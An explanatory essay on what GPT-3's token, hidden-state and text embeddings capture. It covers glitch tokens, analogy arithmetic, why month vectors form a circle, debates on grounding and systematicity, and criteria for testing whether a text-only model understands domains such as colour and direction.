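If a vector improves only when its token appears, a token that hardly ever appears should have a nearly useless vector. GPT-3's vocabulary includes some such rare tokens, known as glitch tokens. OpenAI reused the vocabulary of GPT-2's tokenizer, which has single tokens for strings that were common in the text used to build it. Some of those strings were apparently rare in or absent from the text that OpenAI later used to train GPT-3.

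*SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traces several glitch tokens, including "quickShip", to the code behind an online shop. Willison (2023) suggests in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that the token " davidjl" comes from a Reddit user who posted 163,477 times in a forum for counting. Other glitch tokens are intermediate steps that the tokenizer keeps after building long strings out of shorter ones. " TheNitrome", for example, is left over from " TheNitromeFan".

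Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, asked davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, to repeat each token in the vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand. They then gave ChatGPT lists of those tokens to repeat, and it failed on 374. Of these, 241 were mostly fragments of ordinary words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT turned into "sovereignty". The other 133 produced much stranger results. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", davinci-instruct-beta replied "You are a banana" about as often as "You are not a robot".

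Training explains why these tokens are so hard to repeat. In a model with separate input and output tables, training improves a token's input vector only when the token appears in the text. If the token never appears, its vector stays near its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the training method steadily shrinks the weights. Training also only lowers the output score of a token that is never the correct next token. The model therefore can't make sense of the token in a prompt and has learned never to produce it.

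It's unclear whether GPT-3 has separate tables for input and output tokens. GPT-2 uses one table for both, and Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3's design as the same apart from the attention pattern. But a commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins' post believed that GPT-3 has two. Two tables would together make up only 0.71% of its parameters.

Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-3's token embeddings, so the direct evidence comes from other models. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used the training counts for OLMo, an open model. They found that simple measures of a token's vectors, such as the length of its input vector, correlated strongly with how often the token had appeared in training, from the rarest tokens to the most common.

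They also searched other models for tokens that stayed below a 1% probability even when the prompt made them the obvious next token. They tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and found 67 such tokens in the largest GPT-2 and 200 in GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was on GPT-J's list but not on GPT-2's. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was built from the same data the model was trained on, had only 10. This pattern is strong evidence that a mismatch between the tokenizer and the training text causes the problem. Newer models had the problem too, including Llama 3, released in 2024.

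In a follow-up (*SolidGoldMagikarp II*), Rumbelow and Watkins gave GPT-2 and GPT-J three examples of a string being repeated and then a new string to repeat.

| Model | Glitch tokens | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2, largest | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100% | 100% |

The nonsense strings are the most informative comparison. The models had presumably never encountered them either, but the tokenizer cuts them into familiar pieces, each with a well-trained vector. A glitch token has just one vector, and nothing in it indicates how the string is spelled. A person can see the word "gold" in " SolidGoldMagikarp", but the model processes the string as a single unit that it has learned almost nothing about.

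We can learn little from the position of a glitch token's vector, because it depends on how training started and on side effects of training other tokens. In GPT-J, the average token lies 1.00 from the centre of all the token embeddings, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" only 0.06. In the largest GPT-2, glitch tokens are among the farthest from the centre, at about 3.3 compared with an average of 1.8. An ordinary word such as "north" is very different, since it must have appeared many thousands of times in the 300 billion training tokens.

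### Four things called GPT-3's embeddings

People use the phrase "GPT-3's embeddings" for four different things.

| Kind | What it represents | Training behind it | Available to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | One token, whatever the context | Next-token prediction | No |
| Hidden state | One position in a text, at one layer | Next-token prediction | No |
| Text embedding | A whole text | Next-token prediction, then training on pairs of texts | Yes, for a fee |
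| Elicited similarity space | A set of concepts | Whatever training the answering model had | Yes, by asking questions |

The entries for token embeddings and hidden states describe the base model. InstructGPT's versions would also reflect its tuning.

A token embedding contains what GPT-3 learned about a token apart from its context. The token has the same embedding in every use, so "orange" has one vector for both the fruit and the colour. A word can also have several token embeddings. For example, the vocabulary has separate tokens for "It" with and without a space in front. A rarer colour word may be split into pieces and have no vector of its own. Even if the token embeddings for colours were disorganised, GPT-3's layers might still compute how the colours are related.

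Hidden states contain the results of that work. The five-token prompt "The opposite of north is" produces 480 of them, one for each token at each of the 96 layers. In an example from Karkada and colleagues, "May" can be a month or a verb, but if the prompt makes clear that it is the month, a language model's vectors for the months are arranged more and more like a circle from layer to layer. Hidden states are therefore the best place to look for domain structure. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small model trained to read a property from them. But finding a circle in the hidden states doesn't show that the language model uses it to predict anything.

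Text embeddings are the vectors that OpenAI sold to developers from 2022 for search and for comparing texts. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made models that produce such vectors. The company started with GPT models and trained them further on pairs of neighbouring passages from the internet, without human labels. The model reads each passage separately, and its last-layer hidden state at an end marker becomes the passage's embedding.

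This further training, called contrastive training, works on a batch of M pairs at a time. It computes the cosine between every first passage and every second passage, then multiplies each cosine by a learned scaling factor. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the loss is low when the true neighbours get high probabilities. For example, if a passage has a cosine of 0.8 with its neighbour and 0.3 with the only alternative, and the scaling factor is 10, the scores are 8 and 3 and the true neighbour gets a probability of 0.993. The task is much harder with more alternatives, and raising M from 1,536 to 12,288 improved a 300-million-parameter model's score on a search test from 71.4 to 84.7.

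Contrastive training changes what a high cosine between two embeddings means. The largest text-embedding model averaged 91.8% on classification tests, compared with 88.3% for the best earlier model without labelled training data. But it scored only 71.1 on sentence similarity, where an earlier model scored 79.8. Training a smaller version for longer improved its search results but worsened its sentence-similarity score. Neelakantan and colleagues suggest that the two tasks may conflict, because a sentence and its negation are relevant to the same search but don't mean the same thing.

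If a text embedding arranges colours in order of hue, the order could therefore come from next-token prediction, from contrastive training, or from both. Neelakantan and colleagues report that contrastive training was not enough without a pretrained model to start from, so prediction evidently contributed something. Whichever training produced it, the order would still be evidence about passive learning, because the model learned only from text that people wrote.

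Researchers build an elicited similarity space from GPT-3's answers, not from the vectors inside it. They might ask it how similar various concepts are, then draw a map that fits the answers. This works without access to the weights, but the map also depends on the wording of the questions and on any tuning that changed how the model answers.

Even specialists confuse GPT's token embeddings with OpenAI's text embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins at first accused OpenAI of wrongly claiming that GPT's token embeddings all have a length of 1, because the ones they had inspected did not. They later acknowledged in the comments that the claim was about OpenAI's text embeddings.

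### A study of "GPT-3" that examined GPT-2

In *Topological Interpretations of GPT-3*, Sun and Nelson (2023) compared sentence vectors from a model they call GPT-3 with vectors from word2vec and Sentence-BERT. Their GPT-3 vectors have 768 numbers each, while those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 have 12,288.

Sun and Nelson almost certainly examined the smallest GPT-2. They report loading GPT2Tokenizer and TFGPT2Model, the standard tools for running GPT-2, and OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights. The vectors' length fits the smallest GPT-2 but can't identify the model by itself, because the smallest GPT-3 also uses 768 numbers. Their 100 test passages came from a collection of GPT-2's output.

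The study therefore isn't evidence about GPT-3, and some of its results would be hard to interpret for any model. Sun and Nelson made a 100 × 100 table of distances between the passages for each method, and were surprised to find perfect canonical correlations between every pair of tables. Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sums of each table's columns that correlate most strongly. With as many columns as passages, it can nearly always find perfect correlations, even between tables of random numbers.

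Vector length is a useful first check for other studies too, but it can only rule models out, because GPT-3's token embeddings, its hidden states and the largest text embeddings that Neelakantan and colleagues describe are all vectors of 12,288 numbers.

### Adding and subtracting vectors

The most famous claim about word2vec is that its vectors support arithmetic. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the one for "woman", the word with the highest cosine similarity to the result is supposed to be "queen".

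The reason is easiest to see with PMI vectors. For a context word c, the difference between "king" and "man" is ln [P(c | king) / P(c | man)]. The arithmetic works if this ratio matches the one for "queen" and "woman". If "throne" is 50 times as common near "king" as near "man", and also 50 times as common near "queen" as near "woman", the arithmetic gives exactly the right value for the "throne" coordinate. Such patterns arise when attributes like royalty and sex affect word use more or less independently. They are also spread over many contexts. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which analogies still worked after the researchers removed every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen".

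The method works for only some relations. In 2016, Anna Gladkova, Aleksandr Drozd and Satoshi Matsuoka tested it on 40 relations and found that it did far better on inflections, such as singular and plural, than on relations between meanings, such as synonyms and opposites. The usual test also excludes the three input words from the possible answers. Without that rule, the closest word to king − man + woman is often "king".

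Opposites cannot work this way. Suppose that adding some vector v always turns a direction into its opposite. Then north + v = south and south + v = north, so north + 2v = north, and v must be zero.

Opposites can still have a clear place in the geometry. If north is at (0, 1), east at (1, 0), south at (0, −1) and west at (−1, 0), each direction is the negative of its opposite. The arithmetic for "north is to south as east is to what?" gives south − north + east = (1, −2), which has a cosine of 0.89 with south and −0.45 with west. But if these were the only four words, the usual test would still score the answer as correct, because it excludes the three words in the question and only west is left. So a domain can have structure even when the analogy arithmetic fails, and a correct score may be largely due to the exclusion rule.

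### Why the months form a circle

In a cyclical domain such as the months, "one month later" can't be a fixed vector either, because adding it twelve times would have to lead back to the starting month. Yet researchers have found the months arranged in a circle inside several language models, and Karkada and colleagues derive that circle from word counts.

The argument starts from a symmetry in the text. How often two months appear together depends mostly on the gap between them, so January and February co-occur about as often as November and December. The four seasons give a simpler example. Suppose a corrected co-occurrence score, similar to PMI, is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones.

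| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every row is the row above it shifted one place to the right. The eigenmodes of any table like this are waves. One of them is constant, and it disappears when we measure positions from the centre of the four words. Two more complete one cycle per year, with an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 each. The last alternates from season to season, with an eigenvalue of 1 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.2. Multiplying each wave by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates:

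- winter: (0.63, 0, 0.22)
- spring: (0, 0.63, −0.22)
- summer: (−0.63, 0, 0.22)
- autumn: (0, −0.63, −0.22)

The first two coordinates put the seasons in order around a circle, and the third bends the circle slightly into a saddle shape. For the months, the same calculation gives a circle with one cycle per year, a smaller one with two, and so on. For historical years, which don't repeat, it gives an open curve with ripples.

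*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) checked the prediction on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The gap between two months explained 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence scores. In the main circle, the median angle between consecutive months was 31°, close to the ideal 30°. Across the first four coordinates, the months' predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.96, versus 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the labels.

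The months still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months from a table based on English Wikipedia. Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so such words can be used to work out each month's place in the year. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

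Word statistics alone can thus produce orderly geometry. Neither the calculation nor the counting involves experience of winter, or even the ability to read a sentence. Storan and colleagues obtained similar results from 371 Bach chorales, where a program that only counted neighbouring chords produced the arrangement the theory predicts. A circle of months in a language model is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond co-occurrence.

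But the statistics have this structure because the world does. People write about skiing in December because that is when they ski, at least in the northern hemisphere, and word counts reflect some of that pattern. Karkada and colleagues go further and call a colour wheel inside a model trained only on text "a form of perceptual grounding". That seems too strong if word counts can produce the same wheel. The wheel would then show that text contains information about how hues are related and that the model has learned it, which is still a substantial finding about passive learning.

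The theory is proven only for simple word-embedding models. Its predictions also match vectors from several large language models, but those models may form the circle in a different way. Nobody outside OpenAI could check GPT-3's vectors.

The theory also doesn't guarantee that every cyclical domain will look like a circle. Writers may well mention opposite directions together more often than neighbouring ones, as in "north and south". If the score were 0.5 for opposites and 0.2 for neighbours, the two circular patterns would have eigenvalues of 0.5. The strongest pattern, with an eigenvalue of 1.1, would be the alternating one, which puts north and south on one side and east and west on the other. The circle would still be in the next two coordinates, but a researcher who plotted only the first two could easily miss it.

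## What would count as systematic understanding of a domain

A language model's vectors for the months can form a circle that reflects the order of the months, but the model may still be unable to use that order, for example to work out which month comes eight months after March. Researchers disagree about whether a model that could do this would understand anything, partly because they have different kinds of knowledge in mind.

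### Association, categories and theories

Knowledge of a domain can have roughly three levels of organisation.

- Someone with associations knows which things go together. "Doctor" goes with "hospital", but the association alone doesn't specify whether a doctor works in a hospital, owns one or is a type of hospital.
- Someone with organised categories knows that a dog is a mammal, and can apply what is true of mammals to dogs. If mammals breathe air, so do dogs.
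- Someone with a theory knows how things in the domain work, and therefore what can and cannot happen. A tree can keep getting taller for decades, but people stop growing by early adulthood.

A theory in this sense can be ordinary knowledge. It can also change which categories make sense, as the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) retells Murphy and Medin's example of the category "prime numbers or apples". The category seems absurd until one hears about Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm. It then makes sense as a list of things to talk to her about, although apples are no more similar to prime numbers than before.

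Lenci (2023), in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems*, argues that models such as GPT-3 reach the level of categories at most and lack theories. He thinks their internal vectors, including the hidden states, are arranged mainly by association and similarity, with some organisation into categories. He adds that vector arithmetic, which once seemed to reveal richer relations, works in only a few cases. His direct evidence about GPT-3 comes from its answers, not its hidden states.

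### The growing man and Cicero's tobacco

Lenci told GPT-3 that a tree in his garden was 60 years old, had been 180 cm tall last year and had since grown 20 cm. When he asked how tall it was now, GPT-3 answered 200 cm. He then asked the same question about his friend John, giving the same age and measurements, and GPT-3 again answered 200 cm. The arithmetic is correct, but 60-year-old men don't grow. Lenci thinks an intelligent reply would have pointed out that the situation was impossible or that the question had no real answer.

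He concludes that either GPT-3's embeddings don't contain a theory of how trees and people grow, or they do contain one and GPT-3 doesn't use it to produce its answers.

Lenci's other example is a conversation about Cicero. GPT-3 correctly described him as a Roman statesman who lived from 106 to 43 BC. When asked about tobacco, it said that the native peoples of the Americas discovered it and that Columbus introduced it to Europe in 1492. When Lenci then asked what Cicero smoked, GPT-3 replied that Cicero did not smoke, because smoking was uncommon in his day, but that he had written extensively about tobacco and warned people against it.

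The question about John is a weak test on its own, because it presents the growth as a fact and "200 cm" would be the expected answer in a maths exercise. The comparison with the tree is also imperfect. A tree that took 59 years to reach 180 cm grew about 3 cm a year, so a gain of 20 cm in one year would be odd, though possible. Asking GPT-3 directly whether a man of 60 can grow 20 cm in a year would have helped. If it answered no but still gave John's height as 200 cm, that would suggest that it had learned the relevant fact but didn't apply it.

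The Cicero answer is harder to excuse because GPT-3 had already supplied both dates, which put Cicero's death 1,534 years before tobacco reached Europe. It also rejected the false assumption in the question, then made up the writings unprompted. Association could easily produce this mistake, since Cicero is linked with writing and denunciation, and tobacco with health warnings.

Both examples are very small samples, and GPT-3 can answer the same question differently each time. Lenci shows one answer to each question about height, and one wrong answer in one attempt is compatible with any error rate from 2.5% to 100% (a 95% confidence interval). For Cicero, he reports, without giving counts, that GPT-3 sometimes answered correctly that the Romans had no tobacco, but that most answers resembled the bad one. He treats the correct answers as accidents, but they could also mean that GPT-3 had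 the knowledge and used it unreliably. He also doesn't specify which version of GPT-3 gave the answers.

Lenci doubted that larger models or the addition of images would solve the problem, because he expected images to supply more associations but no theories. Later results give some reason to question this, since GPT-4 chose the useful object far more often than text-davinci-003 did in the test of substitute tools described earlier. Models of this general type evidently could get much better at working out what objects can do, though the result doesn't identify what the older model was missing.

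### Whether meaning requires reference

Some critics think that a model trained only on text cannot know what its words mean, however well it organises them. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, and never to the things they stand for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar argument to language models:

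1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only linguistic form, such as written characters.
3. Form alone does not provide enough information to learn the relation.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of things that speakers intend to communicate. For example, "Open the window!" might be paired with the intention of getting someone to open a particular window. To understand an expression is to work out the intention behind it. GPT-3's training text contained a vast number of expressions, but none of the intentions paired with them.

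Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by underwater telegraph. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

The octopus manages small talk well enough. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to respond that way to similar messages. This may well satisfy A, but only because she assumes the sender understood her. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus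 could not help, because that would require connecting the words with real objects. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar plea.

The prediction that such a system would be found out now looks doubtful. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that newer models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. But Bender and Koller's argument about meaning can hold even if the prediction is wrong, because the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects even if A never noticed the deception.

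Piantadosi and Hill reject the first premise, or at least the idea that reference gives words their meaning. People can think about an accordion the size of an aphid, although there isn't one. They also know what a postage stamp is without having considered every possible stamp. If a country issued glass stamps, or stamps too small to see, people could still recognise them as stamps because one pays for them and attaches them to letters to have the letters delivered. According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mainly in its relations to concepts such as payment, letters and delivery. Reference is an optional part of that role and matters more for some words than for others.

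Piantadosi and Hill also question the third premise. People's concepts helped to produce the text, so a learner may be able to infer the relations between those concepts from the text, much as astronomers can learn about gravity from the moon's movements. They cite a 1980 paper by Packard and colleagues, which showed that measurements of one quantity over time can sometimes reveal the geometry of a system with several dimensions. This makes it plausible that text preserves more structure than it appears to, but doesn't establish that it does so for any particular domain.

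Lenci uses the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between referential competence, the ability to connect words with things, and inferential competence, knowledge of how words relate to other words. Someone may know that aardvarks are nocturnal African mammals but be unable to recognise one, or may recognise a kangaroo without knowing that it is a marsupial. The octopus in Bender and Koller's story lacks referential competence, but nothing in the story shows that it lacks inferential competence. Lenci's complaint about GPT-3 is separate from theirs, because he thinks GPT-3 also lacks proper inferential competence.

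Relations between words don't fully determine what the words refer to. Suppose a model has learned only that north is opposite south, that east is opposite west, and that the other pairs are neighbours. All these relations still hold if you swap north with east and south with west. Eight arrangements fit them, counting rotations and mirror images, and the relations can't determine which one matches the world. More text can narrow the choice, for instance by adding that the sun rises in the east, but then "sun" and "rises" need a connection to the world too.

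Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this problem in general terms, noting that indefinitely many networks of representations could be coherent. They distinguish five things that people call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sights, sounds and movements recorded in the same system |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
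| Communicative | What another speaker means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a store of knowledge |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that referential grounding is the kind that matters for the meaning of a model's vectors, because only it connects a representation directly with the world. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations, but that does not explain how the sensory representations come to be about anything.

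A later blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, gives two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have favoured the state because it carries that information. They think language models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can refer to it because they learned about it from others. A model that learns from text gets information about the world from people in a similar way.

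The second condition is easier to meet with tuning. If contractors reward true answers, training will favour internal states that help the model get facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about whether prediction alone can meet the condition. They find this most plausible in tightly constrained domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps a model predict legal moves. In their 2023 paper, they also suggest that examples in a prompt might temporarily give a model the right kind of function.

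On their account, the words InstructGPT produces plausibly refer to things, but it is doubtful that those produced by davinci, the untuned GPT-3 model, do. Tuning might therefore change whether the model's word "orange" refers to a colour, even though tuning probably taught the model little about how colours are related.

Philosophers have not settled the matter. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. But a model could have learned the structure of a domain whichever side is right about reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves stress that grounded internal states would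 not be enough for understanding.

### Whether neural networks can be systematic

A separate argument concerns how a learner generalises. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made it against the neural networks of the 1980s, and Iris Berent and Gary Marcus renewed it in 2019. In Lenci's account, it has roughly these steps:

1. Anyone who understands "The black cat chases the brown dog" can also understand "The black dog chases the brown cat". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity.
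2. Systematicity requires representations with parts, and rules with variables. A rule about "X chases Y" applies to anything that can be X or Y, however little it resembles earlier examples.
3. Neural networks represent sentences as vectors without such parts, so they can generalise only to cases that resemble their training data.
4. Therefore neural networks are not systematic.

One reply is that language is only partly systematic. A word often changes its meaning when combined with others. For example, white wine is yellowish, and red hair is closer to orange. Lenci points out that models whose vectors depend on context are well suited to such shifts, while a fixed rule for combining "white" with any noun would get them wrong. People also extend many patterns by analogy with familiar examples, which is what the critics accuse neural networks of doing.

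This is a good defence of neural networks as models of everyday language, but it works less well for a domain such as compass directions. If Tarn is north of Velby, then Velby is south of Tarn, and the inference holds for any two places, including invented ones. A learner that could make this inference only for familiar places would be missing something important about direction. Lenci accepts that some human reasoning depends on fully abstract rules, and he thinks that language models have trouble with them.

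The third premise is also questionable. GPT-3 uses word order, so its hidden states can differ depending on who is chasing whom in the two sentences about the cat and dog. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a network could even behave like a system of symbols. The symbol AND means "and" because of how it combines with TRUE and FALSE. If some of a network's internal states combine in the same way, they serve the same function, whether or not they look like symbols.

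That is an argument about what networks could do, and the early evidence about what they learned was mixed. Lenci cites studies in which networks trained on artificial languages generalised to new sentences, but not systematically. Other studies he cites found that language models had learned that a police officer is more likely to arrest a thief than the reverse, but this knowledge often depended on particular wordings. He also cites 2022 work by Schuster and Linzen on the sentences "John bought a dog" and "John didn't buy a dog". Only the first introduces a dog that a later sentence can describe as a golden retriever, and GPT-3 failed to make this distinction.

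### Perception, goals and action

*Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020) starts from what people do with words. It argues that a word's meaning is a pointer to a concept, and that concepts connect with perception, action and general knowledge. For example, Marjorie says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, and explains that Fred is her dog. Her friend can infer that Marjorie has to go home to feed Fred and let him out, although Marjorie mentions neither task.

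Their case against text-based models has three premises:

1. Word meanings must support what people use words for, including describing what they see and getting what they want.
2. They can do so only if they connect with perception, action, goals and beliefs.
3. Current models tie words closely to patterns in text and only weakly to any of these.

Lake and Murphy conclude that such models are inadequate as theories of how people represent word meanings. They list five abilities that an adequate theory must explain. The last column of the table covers how far a text-only model such as GPT-3 could show each one.

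| Ability | Example | With text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a scene, or understanding a description of it | "That knife is in the wrong place." | Not for a scene the model would have to see |
| Choosing words to suit a desire, goal or plan | "I am looking for a knife to cut the butter." | Only for a goal set out in the prompt |
| Responding properly to instructions | "Pick up the knife carefully." | Only if the task consists of writing |
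| Making and understanding new combinations | "apartment dog" | Yes |
| Changing beliefs in response to language | "Sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals." | Within a prompt, without lasting change |

The argument is a strong criticism of GPT-3 as a model of human psychology, but it is less decisive about whether GPT-3 could know a domain. The inference about Fred, for instance, relies on facts about dogs that people often write down. Lenci also cites research suggesting that language statistics help explain how people who are blind from birth learn about visual properties. They presumably know something about how colours are related, even though they can't recognise red by sight.

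Perception might not be enough either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The model would have far richer information than GPT-3 and would link words with sights and movements, but it would still learn passively, by predicting records of other people's contact with the world. Piantadosi and Hill accept that perceiving and acting would probably give a machine a more human understanding of language, but they think this would improve on meaning the machine already has.

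Developers have since addressed some of Lake and Murphy's demands. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robotics systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that are trained on images, language and actions together. They think this comes closer to what is needed than attaching an already trained language model to a robot's body, because training can select internal states that help the robot act successfully.

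### Five working criteria

The three disputes suggest five tests of how systematically a model understands a domain, each of which a model can pass to a greater or lesser degree. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of water, which was a meaningful concept before anyone knew that water is H₂O. The discovery enriched the concept by adding to its relations with other concepts. Similarly, a model could have the order of the hues roughly right and still make mistakes with unusual shades.

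| Criterion | Example with compass directions | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| The right relations | North is opposite south and next to east. | The model's answers or its internal vectors |
| Consistency across questions | If Paris is north of Rome, Rome is south of Paris. | The model's answers |
| Extension to new cases | If Tarn is north of Velby, Velby is south of Tarn. | The model's answers |
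| Rejection of the impossible | Nobody can walk north from the North Pole. | The model's answers |
| Internal structure that produces the answers | Changing a hidden state from "north" to "east" changes the answer to match. | Access to the model's internals |

Conceptual role theory requires the right relations, so this criterion comes from Piantadosi and Hill. A correct arrangement is stronger evidence when it is less likely to arise by chance. If we ignore rotations and mirror images, there are only three ways to order four directions around a circle, so a random order will be right a third of the time. There are 11!/2, or about 20 million, ways to order twelve months. A perfect circle of months is therefore much better evidence of order than a perfect circle of directions, although the work on word counts showed that it may still reflect only co-occurrence.

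GPT-3 was inconsistent when its claim about Cicero's writings contradicted the dates it had just given. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) similarly holds that to count as using a representation of something, a system should behave robustly, meaning that minor changes in the circumstances should not change its behavior. Testers also have to allow for consistency by chance. If a model guesses which of two towns is farther north for each pair among three towns, there are eight possible sets of answers. Two are contradictory, such as A north of B, B north of C and C north of A, so pure guessing is consistent 75% of the time. A model that answers yes to everything will also look consistent about Paris and Rome, so the test should include questions whose correct answer is "no".

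The criterion of extension to new cases comes from the systematicity argument, and especially from Berent and Marcus. It helps to rule out memorisation. Yetman compares a memorising system to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so doesn't include 13 × 12. Using invented towns in a test makes it less likely that the answer was in the model's training text. Researchers can also change the labels but keep the relations between them, as in a colour experiment that Yetman discusses. Success is still a matter of degree, because a model may handle new towns but fail on longer sentences.

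The fourth criterion, rejecting the impossible, comes from Lenci's example of the growing man. A fair test needs matching cases that are unusual but possible, such as a boy of 14 who grows 12 cm in a year. Rejecting 90% of impossible stories is little evidence of understanding if the model also rejects 80% of the unusual ones. Testers should also ask both directly and indirectly, because a model that answers correctly when asked whether adults grow may still do the arithmetic when a question looks like a maths exercise.

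The last criterion is the hardest to test. Yetman gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The first condition is too easy to meet to be enough by itself. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the printer's, but only the information about the streets explains where someone using the map goes. Likewise, a model's hidden states could arrange hues in a circle without that circle affecting its answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly warn that some mapping between a model's vectors and a domain is trivially easy to find, so a match in structure can't establish reference by itself.

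Yetman also argues that having a representation doesn't guarantee using it successfully. Someone who holds the map of Toronto the wrong way round will keep getting lost but still has a map. GPT-3's wrong answers about John and Cicero alone therefore don't show whether it lacked a theory or failed to use one. To find out, a researcher would have to look for the relevant structure in GPT-3's hidden states, change it and see whether the answers changed as expected. Only OpenAI could have run that experiment on davinci.

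## Whether GPT-3 recovers the structure of colour, sound and space

Outsiders couldn't inspect GPT-3's hidden states, but they could ask it questions. Colour, sound and space are good subjects for such questions because psychologists and physicists have measured their structure independently of language models. For example, people judge violet to be close to both blue and red, so the hues form a circle rather than a line, and they hear notes an octave apart as alike. GPT-3 was trained only on text, so if its answers fit the structure of these domains, the information must have come from that text or from the question itself. A colour code or a frequency in hertz already contains some of the structure, which complicates the interpretation of answers to questions that include one.

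### From ratings to a map

Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed representing concepts geometrically, in what he called conceptual spaces. Moullec and Douven explain in *Cheaper Spaces* that a concept is a region of such a space, and that the distance between two items measures how dissimilar they are.

Researchers usually need ratings from people to build a conceptual space, and according to *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (2023) this has mostly limited the approach to narrow domains. A language model can also supply the ratings, in a four-step procedure that produces the elicited similarity space described earlier.

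1. Ask the model how similar two items are on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeat this for every pair. Fourteen colours make 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs.
2. Enter the ratings in a matrix with one row and one column for each item.
3. Convert each similarity sᵢⱼ into a dissimilarity, for example dᵢⱼ = 1 − sᵢⱼ.
4. Find a point xᵢ for each item so that the distances between the points match the dissimilarities as closely as possible.

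The last step is called multidimensional scaling. A common version looks for the points that minimise the total squared mismatch over all pairs:

stress = Σ (dᵢⱼ − |xᵢ − xⱼ|)²

Suppose a model gives middle C and the C an octave above it a dissimilarity of 0.5, but gives each of them a dissimilarity of 0.7 from the F sharp in between. Placed at these distances, the three notes form a triangle on a plane. They can't lie on a straight line, because the largest distance would then have to equal the sum of the other two. For the same reason, psychologists draw pitch as a spiral that keeps rising but passes directly above its starting point at every octave.

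A map made this way has no fixed orientation, because rotating or reflecting it leaves every distance unchanged. So when researchers want a score, they often skip the map and correlate the model's ratings with people's.

### Ratings of colours, sounds and tastes

Researchers studied colour in smaller language models before they studied it in GPT-3. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared models' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a colour coordinate system in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look.

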